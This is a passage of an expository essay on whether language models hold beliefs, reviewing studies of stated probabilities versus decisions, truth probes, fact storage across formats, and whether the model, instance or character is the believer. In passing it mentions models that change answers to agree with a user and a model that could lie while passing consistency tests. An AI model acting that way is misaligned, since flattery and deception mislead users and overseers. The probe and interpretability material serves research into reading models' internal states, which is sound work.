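A stated probability can predict a model's decisions well and still omit information the model uses to make them. Suppose a model gives a 30 per cent probability of heart disease to each of 300 patients, 90 of whom have it. When asked for a diagnosis, the model classifies 100 of the 300 as having the disease. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information about the disease, about 30 of those 100 should be ill, the same proportion as among the rest. If 50 of them are ill, the model's decisions must depend on information that its stated probability leaves out.

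In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang, Wilder and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in four models, using heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In separate conversations, they asked each model for the probability of a condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or make no diagnosis. In all sixteen combinations of model and condition, the decision contained some information about the patient that the stated probability did not.

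To measure how much a model's decision added to its stated probability, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true diagnosis from the probability alone, then from both together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, but by only about 5 or 6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The researchers conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is fair as an average, but for heart disease alone the reduction was 22 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 10 per cent for GPT-5 at the higher level of reasoning.

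Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' choices shifted consistently as the stated probability rose. In nine of the sixteen combinations, the choices clearly did. In six, the evidence was compatible with a weaker relation, and in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, the choices did not follow the probability consistently. They prove that a model which passes both tests is indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from some roughly rational agent that really holds the stated probability. This is the most that tests of outputs can establish without assuming what the model wants. Passing both tests doesn't prove that the model believes what it says, since a sufficiently good liar would also pass.

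These findings are compatible with the share of over 90 per cent. Smolin and Wilder measured how well a stated probability predicts a model's other responses, while Yamin and colleagues tested whether the model's decisions reveal anything about the patient beyond that probability. When Smolin and Wilder repeated the second test with the latent belief in place of the stated one, the decisions of capable models added little. Some of what a model omits from its stated probability may therefore show up when we ask it about the same patient in other ways.

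### Bets that go against stated confidence

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) got much worse results from seven older models. They used 366 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They first asked each model for its confidence that the event would happen, then showed it a market probability and asked it to bet part of $100. A model that thinks an event is 60 per cent likely should bet on it if the market probability is 45 per cent. No model bet on the side favoured by its stated confidence in more than 79 per cent of cases, and OpenAI's models often bet against their stated confidence more than they bet with it.

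Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so the problem was not just that they didn't understand betting. Their bets weren't random either, because their direction mostly stayed the same when the researchers changed the goal from maximizing money to maximizing the logarithm of money.

Pal and colleagues' results probably differ from Smolin and Wilder's partly because of the models tested. Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, two versions of Gemini 2.5 and three smaller open models, and Smolin and Wilder also found that less capable models are less coherent. But the experiments also differ in two other ways.

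One possible reason for the inconsistency is that the models had more information when they bet. The question about confidence didn't mention the market, but the betting prompt gave the market's probability and told the model to form its own estimate. A model that first said 60 per cent might see the market's 45, reconsider, settle on 42 and bet against the event. That bet would fit its new belief, but Pal and colleagues would count it as inconsistent with the old one. The prompt warned that the market might not reflect the true odds, so it isn't clear how often this happened. In Smolin and Wilder's bets, the payoffs came from a fixed list and gave the model no information about the patient.

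The other difference is in how the researchers scored the responses. If a model's estimate is 47 per cent and the market's is 45, a slight bias against betting on events happening is enough to make it bet the wrong way. Smolin and Wilder's main test scores the order of cases and fits a threshold to each prompt, so a model with the same slight bias on every question would still score well.

Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. A model should be more willing to give up an answer when it is less confident in it. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that confidence and persistence always rise together, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. The score for Llama 3.1 8B depended on how the researchers measured its confidence. On one set of factual questions, the score was 0.64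 when they asked each question a hundred times and counted how many answers agreed. It was −0.89 when they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to the reply "true".

The same model thus seemed fairly consistent on one measure of confidence and almost perfectly inconsistent on the other, even though the questions were the same. This is a good reason to infer a belief from many responses instead of identifying it with any one of them. Pal and colleagues think that their measures may all fail to capture the confidence a model acts on, or that the models may have no fixed confidence to measure. They suspect that both explanations are partly right.

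A similar gap appears without a market price, so the price's influence can't be the whole explanation. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) examines whether models decline to answer when a wrong answer carries a penalty. The models' stated confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right, but they mostly failed to act on it and kept answering even when the penalty was so high that they lost heavily. In the earlier formula, these models may have had a reasonable *z* but a threshold that hardly moved when the instructions changed. We could still predict their behaviour from their beliefs, but only if we also knew that they were strongly inclined to answer.

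### Beliefs that break the rules of probability

The probabilities a model gives can predict its decisions without obeying the rules of probability. Suppose a model thinks a patient is as likely to smoke as not, and gives a 30 per cent chance of heart disease if he smokes and 10 per cent if he doesn't. It should then give 20 per cent when it doesn't know whether he smokes. Yamin and colleagues tested this rule with various facts about patients, and the models usually broke it by much more than a standard statistical method trained on the same data. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this test. Yamin and colleagues point out that people can sincerely hold inconsistent probabilities.

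Bayes' rule specifies how much a degree of belief should change in response to evidence. If a model gives a patient a 20 per cent chance of being ill, the odds are 1 to 4. If the patient then tests positive, and by the model's estimate a positive result is three times as common among ill people as among healthy ones, the odds should rise to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to use evidence. They measured the "information processing gap", which is how far a change in belief departs from Bayes' rule. Some methods followed the rule closely, while others seemed to use a rule of thumb the model had learned.

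The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task, so a model can break Bayes' rule and still make good decisions. Chen and colleagues infer that the probabilities the models start from are wrong. In the example, if a positive result is actually ten times as common among ill people as among healthy people, the correct probability is about 71 per cent. A model that applies Bayes' rule perfectly to its own figure of three times will reach 43 per cent, and a model that jumps to 70 per cent whenever a test is positive will do better.

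A model can have a latent belief in Smolin and Wilder's sense even if that belief doesn't fit its beliefs about other questions, or didn't change correctly in response to evidence. Their test checks only whether a single belief about a single question guides many responses. A model could pass it for heart disease and for smoking separately, and still give probabilities for the two that don't fit together.

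*From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) reports that stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation, but the probabilities that models gave in different conversations often broke the rules of probability. The models also failed to update accurately when they did not reason before answering. This may explain another poor result from Pal and colleagues, who gave models some of the measurements in a diabetes patient's record, then the rest, and allowed only a one-letter answer each time. Every model except GPT-4o gave worse estimates after seeing the extra measurements. Smolin and Wilder, by contrast, let their models reason before each answer.

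### Reasoning that changes the belief

Reasoning may improve a language model's answers, but it can also make them vary. The model picks its words partly at random, so it may reason differently about the same patient each time and reach different conclusions. Smolin and Wilder measured this variation in DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B, using thirty cases from each domain. For each case, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, without being told to settle on a number. They then continued each piece five times and asked for a probability, which gave 750 probabilities for each model in each domain.

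For example, a model might write one piece of reasoning that emphasizes a patient's age, and give probabilities near 30 per cent each time the researchers have it answer from that reasoning. It might write another that emphasizes his healthy weight, and give probabilities near 10 per cent. The choice of reasoning typically accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case. If the reasoning made no difference, answers that followed the same piece would be no more alike than answers that followed different pieces.

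In a second experiment, they had the model write twenty pieces of reasoning for each case and respond to all sixteen prompts after each one. They again inferred a latent belief from some responses and used it to predict others. The predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when the belief was inferred from responses that followed the same reasoning. But beliefs inferred from responses that followed different reasoning about the same case usually had some predictive success. So the models' beliefs were partly shared across conversations and partly formed within each one, which matters for deciding whether the believer is the model or the instance.

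If a model says that a patient is probably ill and then declines to screen her in a new conversation, it may have treated the two tasks differently, or it may have reasoned differently the second time. To tell which, we have to repeat each task many times or start both from the same reasoning. The invented model passes this check because it gave the same four answers all hundred times.

### Beyond single decisions

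Smolin and Wilder's results are favourable, but they tested only yes-or-no unknowns, for which one number can represent the whole belief. A belief about which of five diseases a patient has would require a probability for each disease, and the formula would have to relate all five probabilities to the model's choices.

Their prompts also supplied the relevant information (the patient's age and weight), whether the model was estimating a probability or accepting a bet. The invented model has to recall Australia's capital from training, and it may fail to do so when it receives a request for a holiday. The sixteen prompts could not have revealed that kind of failure because they left so little to recall.

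Finally, each decision was a single step. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studies models playing games in which they must keep revising their beliefs about what they can't see. The models could revise their beliefs approximately as Bayes' rule requires, but did so less well as the games went on. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studies models that search for the best candidate by proposing a batch, seeing the results and proposing another. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs by having another model read their reasoning and by inferring them from the batches proposed. New results changed the models' beliefs more than they would have changed a rational agent's.

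A model that revises its beliefs badly may still act on whatever it believes at each step, but we would find it harder to work out what it believes. Dennett's method begins with what a system ought to believe given its evidence, and this becomes a worse guide with every round in which the model strays from the evidence. We would have to keep asking the model, or watching what it did, to know what it believed by the tenth round.

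## Looking for beliefs inside the model

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's beliefs from what it wrote. A representationalist also wants to know what happens inside the model, because two models could give the same answers from different internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein think language models are well suited to this investigation. A model does much less than a person, so its behaviour gives less evidence of what it believes. But researchers who have its weights can record every activation, change any of them and run the same text again, which nobody can do with a human brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way the model marks a claim as true or false and then uses that mark in producing its text.

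### How a truth probe works

Researchers usually look for such a mark with a probe. They collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and run each one through the model. They record the activations at one layer, normally at the last token, because by then attention has brought in information from the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 32 layers, each layer gives 4,096 numbers per token. The researchers then train the probe to classify each statement as true or false from these numbers alone.

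Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a common kind of probe, which computes

Pr(true | *h*) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)).

Here *h* is the list of activations for a statement, *μ* is the average of these lists over the training statements, and *w* is a list of weights the probe learns. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the total into a probability. Researchers call *w* a truth direction because the probability rises as the activations move along it.

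Suppose a model had only two activations and the probe had learned the weights 1.5 and 0.5. If a statement's activations are 2 and −1 after subtracting the average, the total is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5, and the probe gives a 92 per cent probability that the statement is true. If both are −1, the total is −2 and the probability is 12 per cent.

The researchers then test the probe on new statements. A common score, similar to Smolin and Wilder's concordance index, takes pairs of one true and one false statement and measures the share in which the probe gives the true one the higher probability. A score near 0 means that the probe almost always ranks the false statement higher. Scores are often high. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more elaborate probe by Bürger and colleagues that classified 94 per cent of unambiguous statements correctly from the twelfth layer of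 Llama 3 8B.

If a probe scores well, the activations carry information that correlates with truth in the statements tested. But a true statement like "Paris is in France" is also widely believed and easy to check online, and the probe could be responding to either of those properties instead of truth.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions that an internal representation should meet before we call it belief-like. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

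Accuracy requires that most of the claims the representation marks as true are true, on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer. A model's beliefs should help explain why it performs so well, and true beliefs do this better than false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on lies could reasonably believe false things, but reasonableness is harder to test and explains success less well.

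An early probe by Azaria and Mitchell (2023) appeared to meet this condition. It was over 80 per cent accurate on a set of statements about common facts, but the statements, such as "Penguins can fly", never contained the word "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method. Training the probe on other negated statements didn't solve the problem.

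Coherence requires the model's marks of true and false to be consistent with one another. If a model marks "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false, we can't say what it believes about the two numbers. The representation should also extend to combined claims, so that a method that works on a sentence about Paris and a sentence about Proust also works when "and" joins them. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that without some coherence, we couldn't understand the model as viewing the world in roughly one way.

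Burns and colleagues (2022) had trained a probe without labels for which statements were true, by training it to give coherent probabilities to statements and their negations. This probe was also unreliable when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased sentences with negations. Coherence can't identify beliefs by itself, because many things other than the truth are coherent. A novel in which Sydney is the capital of Australia could be consistent, and a probe that tracked what is true in the novel would also give coherent probabilities.

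Uniformity requires the representation to work the same way for every subject, so that researchers can read it with the same method. A direction that separates true from false statements about the sizes of numbers, but not about the locations of cities, would fail. Researchers want uniformity mainly because they can train a probe only on questions they can already answer, but want to use it on questions they can't, such as what a model that interviews job applicants really thinks of a candidate. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found some evidence against uniformity even within geography, since affirmative and negative statements about cities seemed to have different truth directions.

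The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when it generates text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. In their example, the model recommends the umbrella, and researchers then shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the representation they changed.

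Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a direction that seems to fail this test. It separated true from false statements in all the domains they studied, but shifting the activations along it made the model's answers slightly worse. Shifting them along directions that worked in only one domain made the model more confident in correct answers. If this holds more widely, the representation that best meets the uniformity condition may not be one the model uses.

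### Where task-relative belief conflicts with uniformity

Uniformity concerns how a model represents truth across domains, so a belief could depend on the task without violating it. Suppose a single direction represents truth in the invented model, whatever the subject and the task. During quizzes, the activations mark "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, but when the model plans a trip, they mark "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. Researchers can read both beliefs with the same probe, so the representation is uniform. The beliefs are not coherent, however, because the model represents a different city as the capital in each task.

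If the model represented truth along one direction in quizzes and along another when planning a trip, it would violate uniformity. A probe trained on quiz questions would then give meaningless results for the trip. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track the truth piecemeal like this, and say it would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. A defender of task-relative belief can agree, since she only needs the model to have some representation for each task.

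This disagreement might also shrink as methods improve. Herrmann and Levinstein say a representation could still count as highly uniform if its location in the model varied, as long as researchers had a general theory of where to look. For example, a probe might need a later layer for "A and B" than for "A", because the model has to assess both parts before combining them. A theory that predicted the right layer and direction for each task could presumably restore uniformity in the same way. Without one, researchers would have to train a new probe for every task, which they could do only where they already knew the answers.

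### Do truth probes work on new domains and tasks?

Poulis and colleagues explain why the early probes failed on negated statements. They trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using simple statements about which country a city is in. From the fourth layer on, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of that kind. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, they scored close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", because they labelled true statements false and false ones true. In these layers, the activations mostly reflected a combination of truth and whether the sentence contained "not". In the middle layers, a more general truth direction replaced this combination, and the same kind of probe worked on both sorts of statement.

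The right layer to probe also depends on how the model has to assess the statement. A truth direction appeared in early layers for simple facts, but much later for sums and for statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes also carried over less well to statements that took several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalling facts.

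In another experiment, telling the model to assess whether each statement was correct changed the truth direction considerably, even though the statements were the same. It also sometimes made probes work better on other factual statements. This is closer to a test of task-relativity than most probe experiments, because it changes the model's task rather than the subject of the statements.

Ying and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to test probes on a broader range of subject matter. Their statements were true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or in ethics, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. But these probes scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing, at detecting when the model changed its answer to agree with a user.

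A probe trained on all the domains worked well in every one of them, including the cases of agreeing with the user. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has truth directions at many levels of generality and that researchers can miss the general ones by training on too narrow a set of examples. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a failed probe that no general direction exists. But Herrmann and Levinstein wanted uniformity so that researchers could rely on a probe in domains where they don't know the truth, and researchers still can't do that if the probe needs labelled examples from each new domain.

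Other results seem less favourable to general directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tests probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. Three sets of factual questions shared a usable direction, but probes mostly failed to transfer to other kinds of question. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions from school science questions, biology questions and questions that invite common misconceptions, in five models with at most 8 billion parameters. On the usual measure of similarity, where 1 means two directions point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles, no pair scored above 0.31 and most scored below 0.17.

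These low scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Ying and colleagues found that this measure only moderately predicted whether a probe would work in another domain. Most of a model's activations hardly vary from one statement to the next, so two probes can weight them very differently and still give similar results. A modified measure that gives these activations little weight predicted success almost perfectly. The researchers also found several directions at right angles to each other, each of which separated true statements from false ones in all their domains. So a model's truth directions can be at right angles without being specific to a domain or a task.

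The papers that compare directions "across tasks" mostly use different questions for each task, and so test different facts. If a probe trained on science questions fails on questions about misconceptions, the cause could be the change in subject, difficulty or format. A direction that predicts whether the model's answer is correct may reflect the model's confidence in the answer without representing the fact in question, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

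### One fact in six formats

To find out whether a belief depends on the task, researchers have to keep the fact the same and change what the model does with it. Elhelo and colleagues did this with 230 facts, 46 from each of five groups, such as countries' capitals and the instruments musicians play. They put each fact into the five query formats described earlier, such as open questions and multiple choice, and into a sixth format, sentence completion. They wrote ten versions of every prompt.

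They reasoned that if all the formats draw on a single store of facts, a model that learns a fact in one format should be able to give it in any other format it has mastered. They call this co-emergence. They tested it on OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using copies saved at 105 points during its training. They counted the model as knowing a fact in a format when it gave the right answer an average probability above 0.6, after adjusting for guessing. Let *E*(*f*, *t*) be the point at which the model first knows fact *f* in format *t*. A single store predicts that

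*E*(*f*, *t*) ≤ max(*E*(*f*, any other format), *E*(*t*)),

where *E*(*t*) is the point at which the model becomes competent in *t*, which again means knowing a quarter of the facts in that format. Suppose the model first answers an open question about the capital of France after 100,000 steps of training, and becomes competent at multiple choice after 150,000. It should then be able to pick Paris from a list by step 150,000. If it can't do so until step 300,000, the prediction is false.

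The prediction was false for 47.9 per cent of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that the researchers could test. For a model with 32 billion parameters, tested on a slightly larger set of facts, the figure was 50.3 per cent. Raising or lowering the threshold of 0.6 made little difference for the smaller model, but raising it to 0.8 reduced the larger model's figure to 33.5 per cent.

These figures are hard to interpret because the bar for competence in a format is low. A model can reach it while giving only a quarter of the facts correctly in that format. Each remaining fact that the model already gives correctly in another format then counts as evidence against a single store, even if the model learns to give it in the new format by the next saved copy. So some of the failures could come from formats that the model was still learning.

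A single store could also hold some facts more firmly than others. When the model first knew a fact by producing the answer itself, it knew the fact on time in most other formats in 40 to 90 per cent of cases, compared with 3 to 42 per cent when it first knew the fact by choosing between options. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer takes less knowledge than producing one. A faint memory of Paris may be enough to pick it from a list but not to name it, just as Schwitzgebel could for years recognize a surname that he couldn't recall.

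The researchers also tested whether the probability of a correct answer depends separately on how well the model knows the fact and how hard the format is. If it does, the difference in difficulty between two facts should be the same in every format, but it clearly was not. In the final version of the smaller model, differences between facts accounted for 35 per cent of the variation, and particular combinations of fact and format for 23 per cent. This is evidence that the format matters, although a single store could produce some of this pattern, since a well-known fact has little room to become more probable in an easy format. Rewording the prompt within a format accounted for another 39 per cent, so an access table with a row for each format will have a lot of variation within its rows.

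### Different parameters for the same fact

Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the parts of a model that give a particular fact in a particular format. They searched four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They left out sentence completion and, where they could, added two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that contains a landmark.

For each fact and format, a computer search chose a set of the model's components, meaning its neurons and attention heads. The search tried to minimize

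necessity + sufficiency + specificity + *β* × sparsity,

where each term is a penalty. The necessity penalty is low if switching off the components reduces the model to guessing on that fact in that format. For sufficiency, the researchers replaced the word "France" in the prompt with meaningless letters, then restored the chosen components to the activations they had when the word was there. This penalty is low if the answer "Paris" comes back. The specificity penalty is low if these changes don't affect the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format. The sparsity penalty keeps the set small, and *β* controls how much that matters.

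The researchers tested OLMo 2 7B on the official languages of countries, using wordings they had not used in the search. Switching off the components for a fact in one format reduced accuracy in that format by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format. It changed accuracy by at most 8 per cent for the same fact in other formats and for other facts in the same format. The results were similar for other models and other facts. In the model with 27 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 10 to 93 per cent in the chosen format and changed by at most 2 per cent elsewhere.

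The researchers did not allow the search to select the same component for two formats of one fact. When they removed this rule, the sets selected for different formats still hardly overlapped. On average, only 5 per cent of the neurons selected for either of two formats were selected for both, compared with 0.4 per cent expected by chance. The rule therefore doesn't explain why the sets are separate. The specificity penalty might, because it makes the search less likely to select any component that matters in several formats.

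### Separate beliefs or separate routes?

Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models store facts separately for different tasks. Another possibility is that the model stores each fact once and reaches it by different routes. In that case, they argue, switching off the shared store should harm the fact in every format, and switching off a format's route should harm every fact in that format. Switching off the components they found had neither effect.

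But the search penalized both kinds of damage, so it would have avoided a shared store even if there was one. There could also be a separate route for each combination of fact and format. Closing the valve on the pipe to a kitchen tap stops the water only there, but this doesn't mean the kitchen has its own tank. The researchers respond that a route which serves only one fact must contain information about which fact it serves, so the distinction between a route and a store doesn't affect their conclusion. This seems too quick, since a route could contain the information that it serves questions about France without containing the answer.

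The test of sufficiency also leaves open whether the model uses separate stores or a shared one. Restoring a component's activations can bring back "Paris", but those activations come from a normal run, so they may already reflect information from a shared store in an earlier layer. A better test would be to search for components whose removal impairs recall of one fact in every format but doesn't affect other facts. If a thorough search found none, the case for separate stores would be much stronger.

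There is some evidence that different tasks draw on the same information in a model. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues (2022) changed a middle layer of an older model, GPT-J, so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower, as we would expect if the completion and the advice drew on the same information. But the information wasn't available for every purpose. Like Jack, the model could get from one name to the other in only one direction, and the text "Rome has a tower called" didn't lead it to mention the Eiffel Tower.

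Even if models store facts separately for each format, they don't necessarily have separate beliefs. Elhelo and colleagues searched for components only where the model already did well on a fact in every format. A single belief that Paris is the capital of France predicts all those answers, so an interpretationist has no reason to attribute more than one. A representationalist could say that the model has several states with the same content, just as a woman can write the time of a meeting in her diary and on her phone without having a separate belief for each copy.

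However, separate copies can end up inconsistent. If someone moves the meeting and she corrects only her phone, she may turn up at different times depending on which copy she checks. Elhelo and colleagues warn of a similar risk for methods that edit a model's facts or make it forget them, because a change that works in one format may leave the others unchanged. Separate storage would explain how the invented model could answer Canberra in a quiz and book a hotel in Sydney, but we can only tell that it does so from its behaviour.

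Written reasoning may reduce such differences. Elhelo and colleagues switched off the same components and compared direct answers with answers that followed a passage of reasoning. When they asked Gemma 2 9B which country a landmark is in, switching off the components for the question's own format reduced the accuracy of direct answers by 20 to 72 per cent, and that of reasoned answers by 12 to 30 per cent. Switching off the components for whichever other format did the most damage reduced the accuracy of direct answers by at most 8 per cent, but that of reasoned answers by 11 to 31 per cent. They infer that reasoning draws on the components for several formats. For example, a model that faces a multiple-choice question might first write a sentence stating the fact, and so use the components it uses to complete sentences.

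Part of this contrast follows from how the search worked. It selected components that damaged direct answers in one format and spared them in the others, and reasoned answers played no part in the selection. Direct answers should therefore show both the largest drops and the smallest side effects. The inference is still plausible, and it affects how we should read Smolin and Wilder's results. The models in their study reasoned before every response, which may have made the models' beliefs look more unified than direct answers would have.

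### From probes to a record of thoughts

To use a truth probe, a researcher gives the model a statement such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and reads its activations. But processing a statement is itself a task, and it is much more like a quiz than like planning a holiday. The probe would probably classify the statement as false, and we would learn nothing about what guides the model when it books the hotel for the trip to Sydney. To learn that, we need to read its activations while it plans the trip. The probes for Othello-GPT were used in this way, to read the state of the board while the model was processing a game.

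Chalmers calls the project of explaining an AI system by its attitudes to propositions "propositional interpretability". He argues that finding the concepts a system is using isn't enough, because the concepts of killing and of humans could be active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to a proposition, because believing that lenders often refuse loans to some group is very different from having this as a goal.

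He proposes "thought logging" as a long-term aim, which means keeping a running record of a system's most important attitudes. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with a probability of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, and then the new goal of making that move. A log for the invented model would show whether it ever judged that Sydney was the capital while it was planning, or only that Sydney was a good place to stay. If the log covered enough tasks, we could use it to fill in an access table.

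No existing method comes close to this. Researchers have to decide in advance which propositions a probe will look for, and they need to know the facts to train it. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent a model's activations using a small number of active features, can find concepts that nobody specified. One study found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, and amplifying it made the model constantly bring up the bridge. But such features mostly correspond to concepts rather than whole propositions. Feng and colleagues (2024) combined probes for names and countries with a probe that detects how the model links them, and could read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Their method works only for a few kinds of proposition in a small invented world.

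Chalmers uses "judgments" for the beliefs active in a system at a particular time. He suggests that a model makes different judgments at different times when its verdict on an issue depends on the prompt. On this description, the invented model judges in quizzes that the capital is Canberra, and perhaps judges when it plans a trip that the capital is Sydney. But it makes the same judgment every time it has the same task, so something lasting in the model must produce this pattern. A defender of task-relative belief can say that this lasting state is what she means by a belief for a task.

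### Why internal readings need behavioural evidence

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that reading a model's internal states is not enough to show that the model believes something. One of their reasons is that a probe can't distinguish belief from acceptance. If a model accepted, for the purpose of planning, that Sydney was Australia's capital, the state that represented this could affect its output, fit with its other states and appear in many domains, so it could meet much the same conditions as a belief. Acceptance, as Bratman described it, depends on the practical situation. To tell whether a model believes something or only accepts it, we therefore have to change the stakes or the evidence and observe what the model does.

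They make a similar point about fragmentation. If a mind has different beliefs in different contexts, a reading from one context won't reveal this, and they find it hard to see how probes could reveal it. They compare research on models with research on animals. Nobody would work out that birds can fly by studying an ostrich feather in isolation, but someone who has watched birds fly can ask what feathers contribute to flight.

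Herrmann and Levinstein already require some behavioural evidence, because a representation meets their condition of use only if it affects what the model writes. Friedman and Duede's argument shows that researchers have to check for this effect in many contexts, but experiments so far have mostly used short factual statements and questions. Probes may still help with fragmentation. Researchers can take readings during several tasks as easily as during one, and they can change a state found in one task to see what happens in another.

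For the invented model, researchers could look for the state that leads it to answer "Canberra" in quizzes and change that state so that it answers "Melbourne". If the model then planned trips to Melbourne too, the state would also guide its plans, and its original choice of Sydney would need another explanation, such as a desire to please visitors. If it still booked hotels in Sydney, the information behind its quiz answers would probably play no part in its travel plans. We would still need to raise the stakes to find out whether the model believed that Sydney was the capital or had only accepted this for the sake of the plan. We could, for instance, tell it that the visitor will lose her job if she arrives in the wrong city.

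## Role-play, changing context and the question of who holds the belief

When the invented model plays the schoolboy who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, it should answer "Sydney" in a quiz. It should also say "Sydney" if the user pastes in a convincing news report that the Australian government has moved there. The model seems to be pretending in the first case and to have changed its mind in the second. But we could say that the schoolboy is a different believer from the chatbot that answers quiz questions, and that neither has pretended or changed its mind. If one believer answers the quiz and another plans the trip, each may have an ordinary belief about the capital, and we don't need task-relative belief to explain the difference.

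### The model, the conversation and the character

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that people who talk to a chatbot are talking to something with quasi-beliefs, and asks what that thing is. As Beckmann and Butlin list his requirements, it should be a single system that processes what the user writes, produces the replies, and lasts through a conversation. Its beliefs and desires should be coherent and match the ones it appears to have.

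He rules out the model itself for three reasons. It is an abstract function that might never run, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs would fit it. The last reason assumes that a believer must have its beliefs independently of any task. Someone who accepts task-relative belief could keep the model as the believer and specify what it believes for each task.

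Chalmers also rules out the hardware as the believer, because one conversation can move between servers. That leaves the virtual instance, the model running on one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to the shopping cart on Amazon's website, which is one cart even though computers around the world maintain it. However, a service may switch models partway through a conversation, for instance to one that reasons for longer. Chalmers therefore takes the believer to be a thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the one before.

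Jonathan Birch (2025) objects that the steps of a conversation are too loosely connected for one mind to last through it. People keep their memories, beliefs and character from one moment to the next, but in his view a chatbot carries forward only the transcript and similar weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries forward much more, because the model stores information about every token and retrieves it when it processes later ones. When Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it draws on 64,000 connections to the previous 100 (8 per layer for each earlier token, across 80 layers), each carrying 128 numbers.

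Some of this information resembles an intention. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line and influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. If another model had taken over after the first two words, "His hunger", it would have received the text but not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a different model would be a different mind, so they prefer the instance to the thread.

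But everything a model normally stores about earlier text can be computed from that text and the weights. When a conversation moves to a new server, the server usually rebuilds this information by reprocessing the transcript. Birch could therefore say that the connections add nothing to the text and the weights, which he had already counted. An interpretationist needn't settle this, because she requires only that one set of beliefs predict what happens throughout the conversation.

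The character is the remaining candidate for holding the belief, and Keeling and Street (2026) defend it against Birch's objection. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described what chatbots do as role-play, in which a model can take on any of a huge number of characters. That description can suggest that there is no believer, because the model is too unlike a person and the characters don't last. Beckmann and Butlin read Shanahan (2025) as suggesting that what a chatbot's "I" refers to may vary with context.

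Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that fine-tuning selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are wary of attributing beliefs to the network, but find it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as readers attribute beliefs to characters in a novel. If we know what the Assistant believes and wants, we can predict what the chatbot will do in new situations.

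When a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may want the character to be wrong or may not know any better. Marks and colleagues use this comparison to explain why chatbots have miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". They think the network probably doesn't know how many there are, so to explain such mistakes they have to say what the network knows as well as what the Assistant believes.

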